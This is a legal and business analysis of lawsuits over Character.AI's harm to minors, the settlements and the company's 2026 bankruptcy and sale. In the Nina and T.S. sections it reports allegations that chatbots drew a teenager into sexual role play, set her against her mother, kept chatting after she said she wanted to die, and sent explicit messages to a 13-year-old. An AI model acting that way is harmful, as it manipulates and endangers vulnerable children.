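Besides showing that Juliana would have lived, her parents must prove proximate causation, meaning that the wrong and the death are connected closely enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. Suicide cases have traditionally failed on this requirement. Toomey (2024), in *The Causes of Minor Suicide*, traces what some courts call the "suicide rule", which treats suicide as the dead person's own unforeseeable choice and therefore as a break in the chain of causation. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in 1881 about a man who died by suicide after a railway injury. In 1994 an Ohio court did the same for a teenager whom an adult had abused, a case close to what Juliana's parents alleged.

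The oldest exception applies when a defendant drives the victim to "insanity" and so to an irresistible impulse to die by suicide. A person who has lost self-control did not truly choose to die, on this view, so the suicide does not break the chain of causation. In 1994, a Wyoming court allowed a case involving years of sexual abuse to go ahead on this basis. Toomey points out that the exception relies on an outdated picture of mental illness.

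The phrase "I will shift" could matter a good deal under this exception. If Juliana believed she was going to another reality, her lawyers could argue that she did not intend to die in the ordinary sense. Her message about a suicide letter suggests that she did.

Courts have also accepted that people with a professional duty of care can sometimes be liable for a suicide. In *Bourne v. Valdes* (2025), Nevada's highest court held that a patient's suicide does not automatically rule out a malpractice claim, even if the doctor did not have custody of the patient. The claim depends on whether the suicide was a foreseeable result of the bad care. The full title of a torts blog's post on the case, *Nevada Supreme Court abandons "suicide rule" and adopts proximate cause analysis* (2025), describes the change as applying to all suicide cases, but the passage the post quotes covers only medical malpractice.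 *Preventing Student Suicide* describes a similarly cautious opening for claims against universities in *Nguyen v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology*. Hero was neither a doctor nor a university, so Juliana's parents could use the reasoning of these cases but not rely on them directly.

Some states have no special rule for suicide. According to HPY Law's *Can Text Messages Or An Airbag Cause A Suicide?*, a judge in South Carolina first decides whether the suicide was unforeseeable as a matter of law, and if it was not, the jury decides. This is closer to how courts treat other injuries. Long (2019), in *Abolishing the Suicide Rule*, found only a slight trend toward this approach, and courts in negligence cases were still generally reluctant to assign liability.

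The Hero transcripts are the parents' best evidence wherever liability depends on foreseeability. Toomey describes an Arizona case in which a court cleared the mother and stepfather of a 14-year-old who died, because he had shown no notable signs of depression, whereas Juliana gave 55 signs in writing. The company could answer that no employee read them, and Montoya says that "there was nobody there to hear her". But a manufacturer has to consider foreseeable dangers when it designs a product, and a company that offers teenagers a sympathetic confidant can expect some of them to confide suicidal thoughts.

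The kindness of Hero's replies also makes the case harder. In 2019, Massachusetts' highest court upheld a manslaughter conviction against a young woman who, at 17, had urged her boyfriend by text message to go through with his suicide. That was a criminal case, but it shows that a court can treat words as a cause of suicide when they encourage it. Hero's replies discouraged it, so Juliana's parents had to argue that the app caused her death by taking the place of people who would have acted. That argument takes more steps of inference than J.F.'s claim of encouragement, but it has an advantage, because an app's failure to alert anyone looks much less like protected speech than a bot's words do.

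### Nina

"Nina" lived in Saratoga County, New York. The Social Media Victims Law Center gives her age as 15 and The Washington Post as 14. She may have been 14 during the main events, nine months before her mother, P.J., sued. P.J. believed the app's bots helped with creative writing, which Nina loved. According to the complaint, bots playing characters from the *Harry Potter* books and similar series drew her into sexual role play and claimed to own her. Another character told her that her mother was "clearly mistreating and hurting you" and "not a good mother".

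P.J. had set time limits on the app. Once, when the app was about to lock, Nina told a character "I want to die", and the bot allegedly kept the conversation going. In December 2024 P.J. read about Sewell Setzer's death and blocked the app for good. Nina attempted suicide soon afterwards and spent five days in intensive care. She had written in a note that the bots "made me feel loved" and gave her an escape into a world where she could choose what happened.

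Because the attempt followed the block, the companies could have argued that losing the app, rather than using it, hurt Nina. Her lawyers would have replied that being hurt by the loss is what dependence means, and that her earlier message showed how she might react to being cut off. The reply seems persuasive on foreseeability but less so on the underlying cause, because a girl who needed an escape may have had troubles that began before the app.

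The law center says Nina has stopped using Character.AI and is "back to her old self". If medical records confirmed this, her recovery would support the claim that the app was harming her, although hospital care and her family's attention would also have helped. Unlike Juliana, Nina could have testified about what she believed and why she kept going back.

### T.S.

T.S., 13, has a medical condition and needed a smartphone for life-saving health apps. Her parents, who appear in the court papers as E.S. and K.S., blocked the internet on the phone, used Google's parental control service, Family Link, and vetted every app she asked for. In August 2025 they discovered that she had been using Character.AI anyway, and they sued within weeks. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google face claims over child safety in Colorado* (2025) covers both Colorado complaints on 15 September, so theirs had been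 filed by then.

The complaint alleges that T.S. became addicted and that bots sent her sexually explicit messages, including one that told her to "humiliate yourself a bit". It describes severe emotional distress, but none of the reports on it mentions self-harm. The law center places her in Larimer County, while the Denver Post report carried by The Star places her in neighboring Weld County. Weld is somewhat more likely, because the newspaper was describing the complaint and the law center's release has at least one error elsewhere.

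Damages would probably have been smaller here than in the other two cases, and causation simpler, since sexual messages can directly distress a 13-year-old. The company would also have struggled to blame the parents. Its spokesperson told Gold that it had launched "an entirely distinct under-18 experience" and a feature that gives parents information about their children's use. The reports do not give the dates of T.S.'s explicit chats. If they took place after those changes, the changes did not protect her, though she might have used an account with an adult's birth date.

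Her parents asked the court to shut down the app until the company fixed the app's defects. Juliana's parents wanted much the same, according to NTD.

### The age rating and Family Link

The suits also accused Google of misleading parents through its app store. Google Play rated Character.AI "Teen", meaning 13 and over, and the law center called that rating fraudulent. One complaint alleges that the people behind the app "slapped a safe for kids rating on it" and made a billion dollars, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025).

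A deception claim usually requires that someone believed a false statement and acted on it. P.J. fits this best, because she thought the app was rated safe for children and let Nina use it. But the law center says she believed it was rated for children as young as 12, which was Apple's rating until July 2024, and Apple is not a defendant. She may have seen that rating in either Apple's or Google's store, since CBS News reported that both had once rated the app 12 and up. Juliana's parents had never heard of the app, so they could not have relied on any rating. If Juliana had an iPhone, as the Post's account suggests, Google's rating played no part in her download. T.S.'s parents never approved the app.

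Google is right that the International Age Rating Coalition sets these ratings. The coalition bases them on developers' answers to a questionnaire, so a wrong rating may be the fault of Character Technologies. But Google chose to use this system and showed the rating to parents in its own store. It also had unusual reasons to doubt this rating, since it had close ties to the company and, from October 2024, was a defendant in Garcia's lawsuit, which described sexual chats with a 14-year-old. Apple had already raised its own rating for the app.

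To prove fraud, the families would have had to show that Google knew the rating was false, which is difficult because an outside body was involved. A claim that Google was careless to keep displaying the rating would have been easier to support, at least for the period after Garcia sued.

Two of the complaints, T.S.'s and probably Nina's, also allege that Family Link failed to protect the girls and led their parents to think the app was safe. Google's statement about ratings does not answer this allegation, because Family Link is Google's own product. How T.S. got around Family Link would have been important, but the "device and app backdoors" that the law center blames could be either a flaw in Google's software or a way in, such as a website, that her parents had not managed to block.

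## How did the suits end, and what happened to the company?

None of the five early suits reached trial. Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle them. The families began dropping their cases for good in October, the same week Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. By early December the company had auctioned the app and chosen a buyer, but a court still had to approve the sale.

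### Safety changes while the suits were pending

The Texas families' lawyers had argued that a safer app would exclude children and refer any user who mentioned self-harm to outside help. Character Technologies took steps towards both. In October 2024 it added a pop-up that directed users who wrote about suicide or self-harm to a crisis line. By 25 November 2025, ten weeks after the Colorado families sued, it had ended open-ended chat for users under 18. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than its peers' measures. In 2026 it also announced closer monitoring of conversations.

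Before the ban, testers for ParentsTogether, an advocacy group, spent 50 hours chatting with the app's bots and recorded more than 600 harmful interactions, or about one every five minutes. The total depends on what the testers considered harmful, and testers looking for harm will find more of it than an ordinary child would. Still, a crisis pop-up does little about this kind of harm, because it reacts to what the user writes, not what the bot writes.

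The ban addressed that problem more directly, but it depends on knowing who is a child, so it can miss a child like B.R., who had presumably given a false age. In December 2025, within weeks of the ban taking effect, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* found the age limit easy to evade. State attorneys general later made the same criticism in the bankruptcy case, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They added that the ban did not cover a feature called Stories, and that a new owner could reverse the ban because it was voluntary.

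The families might not have been able to make much use of the ban at trial. American rules of evidence generally stop a plaintiff from using a later safety fix to prove that the earlier product was defective, because allowing this would discourage companies from making fixes. A plaintiff may use the fix to show that it was feasible, but only if the company disputes that. So the ban would mainly have made it harder for Character Technologies to argue that it could not have kept children out of open-ended chats.

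### From an agreement in principle to dismissal

On 7 January 2026 the parties in Garcia's case told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle, through a mediator. The agreement also covered the Texas, Colorado and New York cases. The companies admitted no liability, and the terms were not disclosed. The court dismissed Garcia's case but left the parties able to reopen it, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of court dockets on the website of the app maker Veisund.

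The families then needed court approval for the settlements. A minor can usually cancel a settlement, like most other contracts. Defendants also want a judge's approval because without it, a child could take the money and sue again on reaching adulthood.

The judge's review also protects the child. Parents may have their own claims against the same defendants, which gives them a reason to accept a split that favours them, and lawyers take their fee from the total. A judge therefore checks whether the amount is fair to the child, whether the fee is reasonable and who will hold the money until the child grows up. This conflict of interest did not arise for the two families whose children had died, but courts often review wrongful death settlements too, for example when a surviving sibling is entitled to a share.

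P.J.'s notice of dismissal describes her agreement as part of a "global settlement" between the same defendants and "numerous claimants". A California probate court, which handles estates and the property of minors, approved the global settlement in July 2026. A referee, appointed by a court to decide particular matters, approved the individual settlements on 11 October. Only six families had brought the five early suits, so the phrase "numerous claimants" suggests that the companies also settled with people who had threatened to sue or whose claims never became public.

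Garcia dismissed her case with prejudice on 15 October, so she cannot bring the same claims again. The Texas case ended the same way on 21 October, after a joint motion. Moen counts four family suits dismissed with prejudice that month, and judging by his references, the other two are Montoya's and P.J.'s. He does not count the suit by T.S.'s parents, E.S. and K.S. That suit very probably ended too, because the January agreement covered Colorado and the same lawyers represented both Colorado families, but its status is unconfirmed.

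Moen's page is the only source given here for the July approval and the October dates. He worked from the dockets and quotes the notices, so the dates are probably right, but court papers would be better evidence. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, also reports that the company settled multiple suits earlier in the year.

### Why the company filed for bankruptcy

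Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026, the day after the referee approved the settlements. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would wind down the app if nobody made a suitable offer. A court filing the next day listed high costs first and also mentioned "potential litigation related liabilities".

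Figures from a sworn declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams, support that order. The news site 404 Media reported the declaration, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises it. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, and another $19.7 million on pay and benefits. Its monthly revenue from all sources, including advertising, peaked at $5.3 million, which would not have covered the average monthly computing bill in any of those years, even before pay and legal costs.

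Adams wrote that the company had tried to cut these costs by moving to cheaper chips, reducing its staff and adapting models that other developers had released for anyone to use, instead of training its own from scratch. It also introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. In August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement.

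These figures suggest that the Texas families' lawyers overestimated the app's running costs at $30 million a month, although Adams's computing figures leave out pay and other expenses. The lawyers were right that subscriptions fell far short of covering the app's costs. Subscription revenue was $2.8 million in the best month and sometimes less than $1 million.

The lawsuits probably hastened the bankruptcy but did not cause it alone. Jason Koebler of 404 Media argued that many AI companies have similar costs, and that the larger ones survive because they can raise new money or subsidise AI from advertising. If so, the suits may have done more damage by scaring off investors than by adding legal bills. Adams also wrote that many employees left because they doubted the company's long-term future. The founders had gone back to Google two years earlier, so the company would have struggled to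 attract investors even without the suits.

### Disney's licence and the sale of the app

Disney made the opening offer, $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, the licence would be perpetual and non-exclusive, so Disney could use the technology indefinitely but others could use it too. In 2025 Disney had demanded that Character.AI stop using Disney characters without permission. The two companies had then signed a services agreement on 18 September 2026, more than three weeks before the bankruptcy.

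Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, reports that Disney's licence covers code for training models and for safety, but not finished models or user data. Disney has also said it will hire most of the company's staff. It would gain the people and their methods without taking over the app that teenagers' families had sued over.

The $20 million also covers "certain Company claims", meaning rights the company has to sue others. The company did not identify these claims in its announcement. Buyers in bankruptcy often acquire any claims against themselves so that nobody can sue them later, and that may be why the claims were included here.

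On 4 November the bankruptcy court approved the auction rules reproduced in the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Disney became the "stalking horse", a bidder whose offer sets the minimum for others. The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, to the fullest extent the law allows. In such a sale, the buyer generally takes on only the seller's debts and liabilities that it agrees to assume.

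Ten days later the company chose an opening bidder for everything Disney did not want. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed in Delaware the day before, offered to pay $10 million and take on some liabilities. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) lists what the bidder would get, including the app, the AI models, the brand, nine patents, and users' account details and chats. The company did not at first name the bidder's backer. The judge approved the bidder only on condition that the company name the backer, and the company identified Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

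Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth more than $32 million, over three times its opening offer. Faisal puts the cash part at $24.7 million. A rival, Immersive Holdings, bid $22.5 million in cash plus other consideration and will get the app if the sale falls through. Nobody outbid Disney for its licence. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the app would continue under its new owner and that it expected both deals to close around 31 December. The court has scheduled a hearing on the deals for 7 and 8 December.

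### Who pays the families?

The settlement terms are not on the docket, and the public record does not show who is paying. Character Technologies, its insurers, Google and the founders are all possible payers. The early bankruptcy filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed do not address how the company will treat the lawsuits against it.

Character.AI may not be able to pay everyone it owes. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million. The two winning bids include about $44.7 million in cash, but the company was losing millions of dollars a month and had to pay bankruptcy lawyers. A family still waiting for settlement money from the company itself would normally be an unsecured creditor, with no claim on any particular asset, and might recover only part of what it was owed.

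The timing suggests that the families avoided this. The referee approved the settlements on a Sunday, one day before the bankruptcy filing, so the parties were probably hurrying to finish. The families then gave up their claims permanently even though they knew the company was bankrupt. Experienced injury lawyers would be unlikely to advise that unless the families had already been paid or someone solvent had promised to pay. Google was a party to the settlement and could easily afford it.

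If Character Technologies paid the families itself shortly before filing for bankruptcy, its other creditors might try to get some of the money back. A bankruptcy court can reverse certain payments that an insolvent company made in the 90 days before it filed, to stop the company from favouring some creditors over others. Payments from Google's own funds or directly from an insurer would generally be safe.

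### What the attorneys general asked for

On 14 October, two days after the bankruptcy case began, a coalition of 40 state attorneys general filed a notice in the case about protecting children and consumers in any sale, according to *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Several of the states had begun investigating the company after Garcia sued. They had tried to negotiate safety terms with it but "could not reach agreement" before the bankruptcy.

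The states' conditions for a buyer resembled the families' demands. The states wanted age checks that rely on more than the birth date a user types in, limits on open-ended chat for minors, and safeguards for users in crisis. They also wanted the buyer to remove characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers. The privacy conditions included a chance for every user to delete their data before a sale and limits on using chats to train models.

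The dispute then shifted to users' chats. The company's records showed more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million whose users had given an age under 18. On 24 November, 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the proposed sale to Smirks and Pangs. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises their arguments from a California press release. They said the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could pass the chats to another owner without telling anyone. It would have to hire only one employee, the company's top lawyer. The states asked the court to reject the bidder and its $350,000 break-up fee (compensation if another bidder won), or at least to exclude children's chats from the sale.

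Their legal argument on privacy was weaker than their outrage might suggest. They cited the company's statement that it did not sell personal information for money. But as Bot Mutiny points out, bankruptcy law gives customer data special protection only when a company has promised not to transfer it, and Character.AI's policy made no such promise. The court still ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to examine the sale. Giella reports that the ombudsman and the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog had objected to Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder but withdrew their objections once they knew who was behind it.

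The states got much of what they wanted for children. Under the deal announced on 2 December, the buyer will receive adults' chats but no accounts or data from users under 18. The company insists that transferring the chats lets people keep using their accounts and is not a sale to a data broker.

Like the chat ban, the exclusion can miss minors whom the company has recorded as adults. In their October notice, the states argued that the company had probably misclassified many minors this way because it had no adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025. If the company sorts accounts by the age it has on record, some children's most private conversations will go to Octave's company along with the adults'. The states could reasonably ask for a better way to identify those accounts, or for a right to have the chats deleted after the sale.

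### The cases that remain

The settlement did not end all litigation against the company. The suit that Gibbs Mura announced in August 2026 was two months old when the company filed for bankruptcy. A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses private lawsuits against the bankrupt company, and a sale free and clear of claims would make it difficult to pursue the buyer for earlier harm. The pause does not normally protect other defendants, so the plaintiffs in that case may end up concentrating on Google and the founders. To win against them, the plaintiffs would have to prove more than that the app was defective.

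On 8 January 2026, one day after the parties in Garcia's case announced their settlement, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character Technologies and its founders. Its suit relies on consumer protection and data protection laws. The state can seek penalties for misleading the public about safety without proving that a chatbot caused a particular child's death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases.

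The account figures that the other states cited come from Kentucky's complaint. About one in ten accounts created by 13 March 2025 had a declared age under 18, which makes it hard for the company to suggest that teenagers were a marginal part of its audience. The true share was probably higher, since children have a reason to claim to be older. The figures do not show how many of those children had harmful conversations.

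The bankruptcy does not necessarily stop Kentucky's case either. The automatic pause has an exception for governments enforcing laws that protect the public, so the state can generally continue its case and seek a court order, but it would need to go through the bankruptcy process to collect money. An order against Character Technologies may achieve little once the company no longer runs the app. To change how the app works for children, Kentucky may have to persuade the bankruptcy court to impose conditions on the sale, or sue the new owner if it breaks the law.
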